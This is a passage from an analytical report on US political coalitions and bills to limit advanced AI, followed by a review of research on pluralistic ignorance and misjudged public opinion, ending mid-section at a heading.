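A person who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

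No Republican appears to have joined the bill. In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) names no others and reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

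New support has come mostly from the left. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI in mid-September, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat in November, has supported similar proposals, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). Employees of leading AI companies also endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

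Republicans have sponsored other bills. On 29 September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the bill, a federal programme would assess advanced systems, including any that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains and modify themselves to escape control. Hawley describes the danger much as Sanders and Casar do, but he would have officials evaluate such systems first. His bill went to the same Senate committee and has also had no floor debate.

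Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Common Dreams reported. The act's guidelines are voluntary, so it imposes no limit in the sense used here. Three bills are too few to show a pattern, but the one that would restrict developers most has the narrowest political support.

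### The reasons supporters give

Sanders and Bannon disagree on most issues and sound most alike when they talk about concentrated wealth. Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Bannon told the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on 15 September 2026, that American citizens "are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Hawley makes the related argument that AI works against the working man.

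Jobs are central to this case. In October 2025 Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. A ban on superintelligence would only partly address that fear, since a company doesn't need superintelligence to replace a call-centre worker or a junior programmer. It would also do little about the wealth that AI companies already have.

Social conservatives tend to emphasise families. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists hope to use technology to surpass the limits of human nature. The most immediate form of this concern is that children become emotionally attached to chatbots. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harms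 from AI companion apps. The work, which included training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, did not require him to take a position on superintelligence.

Many religious leaders speak of human dignity when they discuss AI. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025, two days after his election, that AI posed new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour, though he did not call for a ban. His concern would apply even to an AI system that worked perfectly and obeyed its owners, if it took over work that gives people's lives meaning.

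AI safety researchers worry most that people could lose control of very capable systems, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Sanders has increasingly adopted this argument. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he told the Pro-Human Assembly (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, he cited Hinton and Bengio on the risk of extinction. He acknowledged that experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

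National security is another reason to limit AI. A model that helps design a biological weapon is dangerous in an enemy's hands even if it always follows instructions. Bannon worries especially about the Chinese Communist Party getting American AI, so he wants controls on who can use the technology as well as on what companies build.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. A teachers' union that signs a declaration about human control may be far more concerned about classrooms and jobs than about extinction.

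### The case against

At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, Trump repeated his argument about a race with China and again opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He has linked limits on AI to foreign interference as well as economic loss, which may appeal to the many Republicans who prefer that the United States set its own AI rules.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a fuller case against the Sanders-Casar bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called the ban "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that its benefits are already tangible while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He also expects China to keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States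 does, so he thinks a ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger.

The argument about China is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the domestic pause would not depend on them, and negotiations could take years. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

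Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan managed to negotiate nuclear arms control with Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors could count missiles, but they may find it much harder to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work in a data centre. Both sides would also have to want the agreement. Yet if nobody could control a superintelligence, winning the race to build one would protect no one, and Castro's point that the danger would remain if China built it would be a good reason to seek a treaty.

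His claim that many of the worst risks are speculative is fair for extinction, which nobody can observe in advance. It is less convincing for smaller losses of control, given the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree largely about whether such failures will stay small and fixable as models become more capable.

In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen made a moral argument for developing AI quickly. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. If AI is about to produce major new medicines, a long pause could mean that many people die who would otherwise have been saved. But continuing could also cause a catastrophe, and Andreessen's conclusion depends on the chance of that being very small.

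David Sacks, the former White House adviser, blamed public hostility to AI on what he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex". Safety groups do spend money to influence the public. The Future of Life Institute planned an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, and it also pays video creators to cover the subject. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to relationships. If the campaigners had created most of the hostility, existential risk should rank higher. The industry's allies also fund large political committees, and Sacks has started one.

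The technology industry is divided. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to more oversight puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Yet OpenAI also backs committees that accuse the safety movement of holding back American progress and of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

Some Democrats have also opposed strict rules. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a state safety bill for the largest models in 2024, after Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it. His position has since changed, and in September 2026 he signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. That same month, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be a much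 smaller step than the treaty Sanders wants, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence in both countries.

### Shared conclusions, different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in the 1990s about people who agree on a particular outcome for different reasons. The Senate vote fits that description, because the 99 senators had to agree only that one clause should be removed. Sunstein also described people who share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. The declarations are closer to this, since one signatory might think "keeping humans in charge" requires a treaty, while another might think it requires a label on a chatbot.

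Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon disagreed over China at the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping. Bannon, who spoke after him, wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. He listed what he would deny China, starting with "No chips, no black marketed chips".

Sanders and Bannon could both support tighter export controls on chips, since the Sanders-Casar bill mentions export controls as one way to stop superintelligence abroad. But Sanders needs Beijing's cooperation, and cutting off China's chip supply completely would give it less reason to cooperate. For Bannon, a cutoff could make an American slowdown safer, because China would have more trouble catching up. He might therefore accept a pause without a treaty, while Sanders would want the treaty even if the pause had already begun.

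They also disagree about who should act. Bannon said that Congress would take too long and that slowing AI was "going to have to be executive action", which would leave the decision to a president who opposes most limits. Sanders has called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing" and wants a law that would bind future administrations too.

The disagreement over China doesn't simply follow party lines. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, a position closer to Sanders's than to Bannon's. But he did not endorse the Sanders-Casar ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

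The groups could also disagree about when to lift a ban. The table gives a rough idea of how each group's stated reasons would bear on what to do next if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence.

| Main concern | Would reliable control settle it? | Measures it favours most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | Largely | Tests, and a pause until researchers can prove safety |
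| Jobs and concentrated wealth | No, since an obedient system could replace even more workers | Taxes, public ownership, protection for workers |
| Family and children | Only in part | Rules for companion chatbots and other consumer products |
| Human dignity | No | Keeping some kinds of work and decisions for people |
| National security | Only if rivals could not obtain the system | Export controls, security rules, tests for help with weapons |

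Researchers worried mainly about control might then accept development, while unions and many religious signatories would still object. Nobody has such a method yet, so the coalition can probably stay united behind a temporary ban for some time. It is likely to divide sooner over other parts of a law.

In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and he has proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from it. Many conservatives who want to restrain those companies would reject the tax. The fund would also give the public a financial stake in the companies' profits, which a long pause might reduce. A bill that included both the fund and the ban would please some of Sanders's supporters but drive away potential Republican allies.

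### What each act costs the person who takes it

Signing an open letter takes little effort and binds nobody. Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause in advanced AI development, then founded xAI to compete in that field. Most of the letter's more than 30,000 signatories were presumably not in a position to start an AI company, but his case shows that a signature alone can be a poor guide to what a signatory will do later.

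Neither Bannon nor Rice holds office, so they do not have to vote on a bill or run an AI programme. Their signatures are still informative, because people with national reputations rarely want to look foolish in front of their own side. Bannon also puts himself at odds with a president he supports. But he was already criticising technology companies to a sympathetic audience, so signing the declarations probably did him little harm.

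The following ranking orders acts by their likely risk to the person, from lowest to highest. The order is a judgement, and someone who gave more weight to donations or party loyalty might arrange the middle rows differently.

| Act | What the person risks |
|---|---|
| Signing a declaration as a private citizen | Some embarrassment |
| Voting with 98 other senators to remove the moratorium | Little, because critics can hardly single anyone out |
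| Sponsoring a strict bill as a progressive | Attacks funded by the industry, though most supporters will approve |
| Opposing the moratorium as a Republican governor | A dispute with the president's allies and possibly with donors |
| Sponsoring mandatory evaluations as a Republican senator | The same dispute over a longer period, on behalf of a new federal power |
| Publicly endorsing a ban while working for an AI company | A job, and perhaps a career in the industry |

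The Senate vote ranks low even though it had the most direct legal effect. Opponents can use a recorded vote against a senator years later, but almost nobody could attack a colleague for voting the same way as the whole chamber.

Compared with other lawmakers, Sanders risked little politically by sponsoring the ban. He is 85, has attacked large companies throughout his career and represents a state that re-elects him comfortably. Casar has more of his career ahead of him, but he leads the House progressives, who are among the most likely to welcome the bill. Both men could still become targets of political committees funded by the AI industry. In his speech at the Assembly, Sanders challenged company leaders to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want strict safeguards.

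The 17 Republican governors took a larger political risk, because they opposed part of their own president's main bill. But they were also protecting their own power and that of their legislatures, which makes their opposition weaker evidence of their views on AI. Hawley's bill is stronger evidence of his, because it would add to federal power, which Republicans usually resist, and he can't explain it as a defence of Missouri's rights.

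The employees who endorsed the ban probably had the most to lose, since they were asking Congress to stop the work that pays their salaries. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said he was not speaking for his employer and that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." People like him were willing to say so publicly, which is good evidence that they believe it. Their forecast could still be wrong, and the few who spoke up can't represent the thousands of colleagues who said nothing.

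No member of Congress has yet had to vote on a binding limit on the most capable models, which would reveal more about where they stand. A Republican who voted for the Sanders-Casar bill would have to defend a ban that two progressives wrote and the president opposes. Some Democrats would also find the vote difficult, particularly those who want safety rules but fear falling behind China. Once Democrats control the Senate's agenda in January 2027, their leaders can decide whether the Senate votes on such a limit.

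## Pluralistic ignorance: how people misjudge what others think

In the strict sense, pluralistic ignorance means that a majority believes it is a minority. Such a group can reject a proposal that most of its members privately want. Many psychologists use the term more loosely. Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, applies it whenever members of a group systematically misestimate one another's attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. If 80% of a party's voters support safety tests but their average guess is 60%, the looser definition applies, even though they still know that they are the majority. A voter who thinks that 60% of her party agrees with her has little reason to keep quiet, but one who thinks that only 40% does may do so to avoid an argument.

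Only a group can show pluralistic ignorance. One person can misjudge what her party thinks, but if others misjudge it by as much in the opposite direction, the group's average estimate is still accurate.

### Related ideas that are easy to confuse with it

The examples below suppose that 70% of Republicans want mandatory safety tests.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most people in a majority believe that they are in a minority | Most Republicans guess that 35% of Republicans want tests |
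| False consensus | People overestimate how many others share their own view | Supporters guess 85%, and opponents guess 45% |
| False polarisation | Each party imagines that the other's opinions are further from its own than they are | Democrats guess that 20% of Republicans want tests |
| Preference falsification | People publicly misstate what they privately want | A Republican who wants tests tells a party meeting that he opposes them |
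| Spiral of silence | People who think they are outnumbered go quiet, so their view looks rarer still | Supporters stop mentioning tests, and soon hardly any Republican hears them defended |

A group can show both pluralistic ignorance, where the average guess about what others think is wrong, and false consensus, where people's guesses rise and fall with their own opinions, though the two sound like opposites. Suppose more than 45% of people support a policy. If supporters guess 45% and opponents guess 25%, both groups guess too low, but supporters still guess higher.

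False consensus can be very strong. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of what people mean by everyday words, found that participants mostly expected about two thirds of others to give the same answer, even when almost nobody did. If people judged political opinion the same way, a large majority would never mistake itself for a minority, so when one does, something else must be lowering its members' estimates of how many people agree with them.

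False polarisation concerns the other party, while pluralistic ignorance usually concerns a group the guesser belongs to. People misjudge even who the other party's supporters are. Ahler and Sood (2018), in *The Parties in Our Heads*, found that Americans thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year and 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender. The actual figures were 2% and 6%.

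The economist Timur Kuran developed the concept of preference falsification, which describes what people say, whereas pluralistic ignorance describes what they believe about others. Either can occur alone. Under a harsh dictatorship, citizens may all praise the leader and all know that the others are lying. Neighbours who never discuss a subject can misjudge one another without anyone lying.

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German public opinion researcher, described the spiral of silence in 1974 as a process in which a vocal minority looks like a majority, the real majority goes quiet or conforms, and its conformity misleads everyone further. She expected such a spiral to last only a limited time.

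### The fraternity vote and the Princeton surveys

The American psychologist Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 about an "illusion of universality of opinions". He argued that people need to know what their peers think but have to infer it from limited and possibly misleading evidence. He and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term pluralistic ignorance in a 1931 book.

Katz surveyed college students about admitting racial minorities to their fraternities. Most white members told him that they had no personal objection, yet most consistently voted to keep minorities out. Fear of disapproval could explain those votes even though the tolerant students were the majority, because other answers in the survey showed that they believed they were a minority. This explanation assumes that the private answers were sincere. Some students may have claimed to be more tolerant than they were, and then voted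 as they wished.

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who later wrote the 2023 review, published the best-known modern study in 1993, using surveys about drinking at Princeton University. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that rebuilds classic experiments to test AI simulations of people, describes three of these surveys.

Prentice and Miller asked 132 students to rate, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they and the average student felt with drinking on campus. The students rated themselves as less comfortable. They can't all be less comfortable than the average student, so they misjudged that student's comfort, unless they were understating their own. In another survey, of 242 students, the researchers added a question about friends and varied the order of the questions, and the gap remained.

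The third survey, of 94 students, was about a ban on beer kegs. Students who felt out of step with their peers were less willing to take action over the ban and felt more alienated. This fits the idea that misjudging a group keeps people from acting, but students who already felt alienated may also have been more likely to assume that nobody agreed with them.

### Why people get it wrong

People can see what others do but not what they think. They also tend to take other people's behaviour more literally than their own. In a 1987 experiment by Miller and Cathy McFarland, participants were confused by an assignment but did not ask for help. They attributed their own silence to fear of embarrassment and assumed the others had kept silent because they understood. A senator who stays quiet about AI at a party meeting out of caution may make the same mistake and assume her colleagues are quiet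 because they have no worries.

People do not always make this mistake. In an experiment reported in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants considered a choice between two designs. When popular speakers were involved, participants expected people to vote publicly for one design while privately preferring the other. When the speakers were anonymous, participants expected votes to match beliefs. People can evidently allow for social pressure if they can see where it comes from. Voters may therefore discount a Republican senator's praise for the president's AI policy more readily than a neighbour's silence about it.

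When people don't discuss a subject, they also have little evidence of what others think about it. Few American voters name AI among their top issues, so limits on advanced AI probably seldom come up in conversation, and a person may never learn what even close friends think.

People may misjudge what others think because the people they hear from hold unusual views. Researchers who studied prisons found that the guards and inmates with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, so each group believed its own members were more hostile to the other group than they were. On social media, a small number of politically extreme users write most of the political content people see, according to Miller's review. Much of the public argument about AI comes from investors, company heads and safety campaigners, whose opinions are a poor guide to what voters think.

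Government inaction may also mislead people about what others think. A voter might reason that Congress would already have passed a policy if it were really popular. Beliefs about public opinion also tend to lag behind changes in it. During the civil rights era, many white Americans stopped supporting racial segregation but went along with it because they thought most other white people still supported it. This lag should be longest when opinion has changed but the law has not, which describes AI policy in the United States fairly well. But there is little evidence that official inaction itself causes people to misjudge public opinion. A convincing test would track people's estimates of public support before and after a legislature adopted a popular policy.

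### Guesses about climate policy

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 American adults in April and May 2021 for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They asked respondents to estimate what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies, and what percentage were at least somewhat worried about climate change. They compared the estimates with polls that Yale University researchers had commissioned from the same survey company, using the same policy descriptions.

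| Opinion | Americans who held it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% |
| A carbon tax, with other taxes cut by the same amount | 67% | 37% |
| All electricity from renewable sources by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| A Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the policies, but people guessed that support was between 37% and 43%. On each item, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low. The published guess for renewable electricity, 39.5%, doesn't match the published gap of 21.9 to 23.2 points between actual and guessed support, which implies a guess of about 43%. The 37% to 43% range includes both figures.

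Sparkman and colleagues call this a "false social reality" because nearly everyone believed the opposite of the truth. Democrats, independents and Republicans all estimated support at below half, although Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats. For the carbon tax and for renewable energy on public land, the average estimate of national support was lower than actual support among Republicans.

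The survey gives only weak support to the usual explanations. Estimates were 25.5 points too low on average in the states where Joe Biden did best in 2020, compared with 28.1 points in the states where Trump did best. They were about 2 points more accurate in states with many climate protests than in states with few. Regular users of every type of news outlet were off by 25 to 30 points, and people with doctorates were only 1 point more accurate than people who had never finished high school. Personal ideology mattered more. The average error was 22 points among the very liberal and 33 points among the very conservative, as false consensus would predict. But because even the very liberal were off by that much, most of the error must come from something these groups share.

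Sparkman and colleagues argue that a flattering description of a policy cannot explain the gap, because the guessers read the same description. But the support itself may still be weak. Some of the 66% who told Yale they supported a Green New Deal had probably never thought about it before the survey. A respondent who guesses 38% may be thinking only of people who would defend the policy in an argument or vote for it, and her guess could be nearly right for that group. The same doubt applies to AI, since many voters who accept a ban in one poll question prefer guardrails in the next.

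People may overstate their support when a survey asks them to promise money. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, analysed a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries, taken in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed that 43% would. The gap averaged 28.7 percentage points across countries. However, respondents did not have to pay anything. If they were predicting who would really pay, their guesses about others may have been more realistic than their answers about themselves.

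Guesses were higher in countries where more people said they would pay. People may know something about others in their country, or they may assume that others resemble themselves. Powdthavee and Geiger favour the second explanation, combined with a general tendency to guess too low.

### Guesses about protecting future generations

Psychologists at Arizona State University and Boston College found that Americans misjudge each other's views on protecting future generations at least as badly as they do on climate change. Partisan media might account for the errors about climate change, which divides Democrats from Republicans much more. The psychologists ran eight studies with 6,464 Americans, published in 2025, on proposals that included reports by Congress on the long-term effects of its laws, a United Nations conference on future generations and a retirement age of 75 for federal judges.

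In July 2024, 1,000 adults gave their own views on 20 such proposals. Support ranged from 70% to 87%. A majority of Republicans supported every proposal except a bill to move from fossil fuels to renewable energy, which 48% of them supported. A few weeks later, a separate sample of 1,000 adults guessed how many Americans supported each proposal. For each proposal, the average guess was 28 to 46 points too low. Across all 20, support averaged about 80% and the guesses about 41%.

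Democrats and Republicans made errors of nearly the same size. A large misperception therefore does not require strong party conflict, which makes this case more relevant to AI than climate change is. Voters in both parties support most AI safety rules, and without this finding, one might expect them to know it. The psychologists suggest that people find it more comfortable to blame government inaction on a lack of public support than to conclude that their political system is not working. They did not test this explanation, and a lack of information would also fit their results.

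The psychologists defined support broadly. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option, and anyone who chose "somewhat support" or higher counted as a supporter. Many of the proposals were also hard to oppose, such as honest public spending on behalf of future generations, and none was presented with a cost. Respondents guessing others' support may have used a stricter definition, which could explain part of the 39-point gap.

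In the last study, the psychologists tried to correct the error. They recruited 796 adults online and asked them to guess the level of support for the ten proposals that people had misjudged most. About half then saw bar charts of the real figures, and everyone guessed again and gave their own opinions.

| Measure | Saw the real figures | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Average second guess | 76.3% | 50.3% |
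| Own support, on a scale from 1 to 6 | 5.03 | 4.71 |

Among those who saw the charts, the average guess rose by almost 25 points from 51.7%, which mostly shows that they remembered what they had just read. The charts also had a modest but real effect on their own support, a difference of 0.32 points on the six-point scale, or 0.37 standard deviations. By comparison, a thought exercise about our duties to people in the distant future raised support by 0.21 standard deviations in one sample and had no clear effect in a national one.

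The correction may matter less outside a survey. The psychologists measured opinions straight after showing the charts, and some participants may have raised their own answers because they could tell what the study was about. Participants were not asked to act on their opinions, such as by writing to a senator or defending a proposal to a sceptical friend. Their initial guesses of public support were also about 50%, roughly 10 points higher than the national sample's average for the longer list. They badly underestimated the majority, but on average they did not think that supporters were a small minority, so the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance fits them poorly.

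### The objection that people pull every percentage towards a default

People misjudge nearly all percentages, including ones that have nothing to do with opinion. When YouGov asked Americans to guess the size of various groups, they put gay and lesbian people at 30% of adults (really 3%), bisexual people at 29% (really 4%) and transgender people at 21% (really 0.6%). But people underestimate large groups, such as Christians. If they underestimate all large percentages, a low guess of support for a popular policy may not be evidence of how they see public opinion.

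Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, offer a general explanation. A person who is unsure of a number sensibly combines what she knows about it with a default, meaning her idea of what such numbers usually are. She also seems to think in odds more than in percentages. A share of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, because four people are in the group for every one outside it. The logit of a share is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the logit of 50% is zero. The guess is then a weighted average:

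logit(guess) = *g* × logit(truth) + (1 − *g*) × logit(default)

The weight *g* runs from 0, where the person reports her default regardless of the truth, to 1, where she reports the truth exactly.

Take a policy that 80% of people support, with *g* = 0.5 and a default of 50%:

1. The logit of 80% is ln(4), or about 1.39, and half of that is about 0.69.
2. The logit of the default is 0, so it adds nothing.
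3. A logit of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1, so the guess is 67%.

A person with no mistaken ideas about public opinion would therefore guess 13 points too low. The formula gives a guess of 40% only if the default is much lower, at 10%. The logit of 40% is about −0.41 and the truth still contributes 0.69, so the default has to contribute −1.10, and its own logit must be about −2.20.

The result depends on *g*, which researchers have to estimate.

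| Weight on the truth (*g*) | Guess for a true 80%, if the default is 50% | Default needed for a guess of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 74% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% |

If people adjust their guesses towards 50% when they are unsure, their guesses for a true majority never fall below half. Random error can lower the average guess, because a person guessing about a true 90% can be at most 10 points too high but as much as 90 points too low. However, *Unrealistic comparative optimism* notes that such errors move averages towards the midpoint of the scale, not past it. Average guesses of about 40% for views that two thirds or more of Americans hold must therefore have another cause.

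The ordinary compression of percentages still accounts for a good part of the gap. With a weight of 0.25 and a default of 50%, YouGov's true figures of 3%, 4% and 0.6% become guesses of 30%, 31% and 22%, all within 2 points of what people said. The same settings turn a true 80% into 59%. If a policy has 80% support and the average guess is 40%, compression would explain about half of the 40-point error, and the rest would need a separate explanation.

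That explanation need not be specific to climate change or future generations. People may think that most political proposals are unpopular and so use a default of 27% for all of them. They would still be wrong about the public, but not because of the subject. Both American studies asked only about popular policies, so they cannot rule this out. Asking about unpopular ones too would help. A weight of 0.5 with a default of 10% and a weight of 0.25 with a default of 27% both turn 80% support into a guess of 40%. For a policy with 20% support, however, the first pair gives a guess of 14% and the second gives 25%.

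There is strong evidence for the general explanation when people estimate the size of groups. Landy and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 11,527 people in 14 countries and found that people overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases. Once the researchers used a model to account for the pull towards a default, the typical error fell from 17 points to 6. In many cases the remaining error was in the opposite direction. For example, people in most countries overestimated their immigrant population, but by less than the model predicted. However, the researchers fitted the model to the same answers they used it to explain, and estimating the number of immigrants is a different task from estimating support for a policy.

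Newer experiments suggest that the pull towards a default only partly explains people's misestimates, even for groups. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, point to tests in which 45% of the faces shown were Black and participants put the share above 50%. Adjusting towards a default below 50% for a minority could not produce such a guess. They argue that minorities stand out in perception and memory, and that this probably operates alongside the pull towards a default. Ahler and Sood likewise concluded from experiments that people's mistaken ideas about the parties are genuine and not a by-product of poor numeracy.

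### Errors in the other direction

People sometimes overestimate how common an opinion is. The Princeton students thought their peers were more comfortable with drinking than they were. A 1972 study at Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, found that students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and staff were the most vocal. The direction of the error seems to depend on who is most vocal, so measurement is needed to tell whether people underestimate support for limits on AI.

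In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how common some views were and underestimated others. They asked 3,653 people in 11 countries to estimate the share of their compatriots who held each of five positions on climate change. In Brazil, people underestimated the share who thought humans were mainly responsible by about 12 points. In China, people overestimated that share by about 17 points and underestimated the share who thought humans were partly responsible by 29 points. In every country, people overestimated the share who denied that the climate is changing, by 6 to 11 points.

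When Geiger and colleagues combined the two groups who accept some human responsibility, people in all 11 countries underestimated the total, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 points in Brazil. But the true totals were between 71% and 88%, so people in every country still guessed, on average, that this combined group was a majority. A tendency to guess closer to 50% could explain all of this error, but not all of the much larger errors Americans make about climate policy.

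Republicans' guesses about other Republicans also vary by policy. In *Central and Peripheral People in a Social Representation Network*, 1,000 respondents estimated Republican voters' support for five climate policies. They underestimated support for four, including wind and solar farms, but were nearly right about a carbon tax. Republican politicians have argued against carbon taxes for years, so Republican voters may have heard more about what their own side thinks of that policy than of the other four.

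### How to measure it

A researcher needs to know at least what share of a group holds a view and what share its members think holds it, and both questions need the same wording and the same population. A survey that asks Republicans what "Americans" think cannot show whether they misjudge their own party. Accuracy may also depend on how close the group is to the respondent. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) found that Americans were more likely to overestimate the number of people of colour in the nation than in their own neighbourhood. Sparkman and colleagues, by contrast, found that people judged opinion in their own state no more accurately than national opinion.

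Large errors are common whatever the subject. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people. They counted an answer as correct if it lay within half a standard deviation of the truth. Only a fifth of the beliefs had a majority of correct answers, even by that fairly lenient test. The errors were mostly on one side of the truth, and they were much larger when people judged a group they did not belong to. Random mistakes would fall more evenly, but a general habit of underestimating large shares would also produce one-sided errors, so this pattern does not settle the argument about defaults.

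It is also hard to tell whether a wrong answer reflects a mistaken belief or no real belief at all. In the climate survey, many guesses clustered around 50% and 25%, and a respondent who types 50 may have no idea. *Measuring Misperceptions*, an article on wrong answers to factual questions, argues that even people who claim to be certain are often guessing from faulty reasoning, while those who admit doubt are guessing almost blindly.

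In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, Carlson and Hill try to separate error from uncertainty. They ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities, pay them a little for accuracy, and then give them information step by step to see how they revise their answers. In an ordinary poll, a Republican who is sure that only 40% of her party wants safety tests gives the same answer as one who is guessing 40%. The one who is sure may keep quiet because of her belief and may distrust a poll that contradicts it. The one who is guessing has no firm belief to keep her quiet, and a single credible figure might change her answer.

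## Whether voters, officials and AI insiders know how many share their view

No published survey seems to have asked Americans to guess how many other people, or members of the other party, support limits on advanced AI. It is therefore unclear whether the large majority of people who support safety tests and off switches know they are in the majority. Researchers have measured how badly legislators and their aides misjudge voters' views on subjects such as gun sales and carbon emissions, but not on AI. The evidence on whether people who work at AI companies know how many others share their view consists of a news report and an analogy with an experiment from the 1960s.

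### The nearest evidence on voters

The closest direct test measured how people feel about AI rather than whether they want to limit it. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others felt about AI, and this made them less willing to use it themselves. If people make the same mistake about policy, they may overestimate how many others want AI restricted. But the mistake may not carry over to policy, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want the government to test the next model. The samples were small, and people who take part in laboratory experiments are rarely typical of voters.

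Americans think the government often ignores the majority. People in competitive states and districts estimated, on average, that 35% of the time federal officials make the decision most Americans would make, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). The average was 35% among Democrats and 38% among Republicans. In a national survey in March 2026, the average was 41% overall, 47% among Republicans and 35% among independents.

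These estimates don't show that people know what the majority wants on any particular subject. For example, a Republican who supports mandatory safety tests but wrongly believes that most Americans oppose them could count the absence of a testing law as a case where officials followed the public. Some respondents may also have taken "the majority of Americans" to mean people like themselves, and so estimated how often officials do what they personally want. The higher national figure among Republicans, whose party then held the White House and Congress, is consistent with that interpretation.

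Most respondents also blamed politicians for polarisation. The Program for Public Consultation asked them to choose between the argument that Congress is polarised because the public is and the argument that listening to the people would help to break the deadlock, because the people are less polarised than Congress. In the competitive areas, between 62% and 88% of Democrats and between 66% and 89% of Republicans chose the second argument. Someone who thought the other party's voters were extremists would probably find that argument hard to accept, so the result is mild evidence against severe false polarisation. But the argument also flatters respondents, and being less polarised than Congress is a low standard.

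Voters may expect less conflict over AI than over most subjects. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center compared Kamala Harris with President Trump, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done "about the same" on AI regulation, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. People who see no difference between the leaders have less reason to assume that the two parties' voters disagree, though the question was only about the leaders.

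### What voters would probably guess

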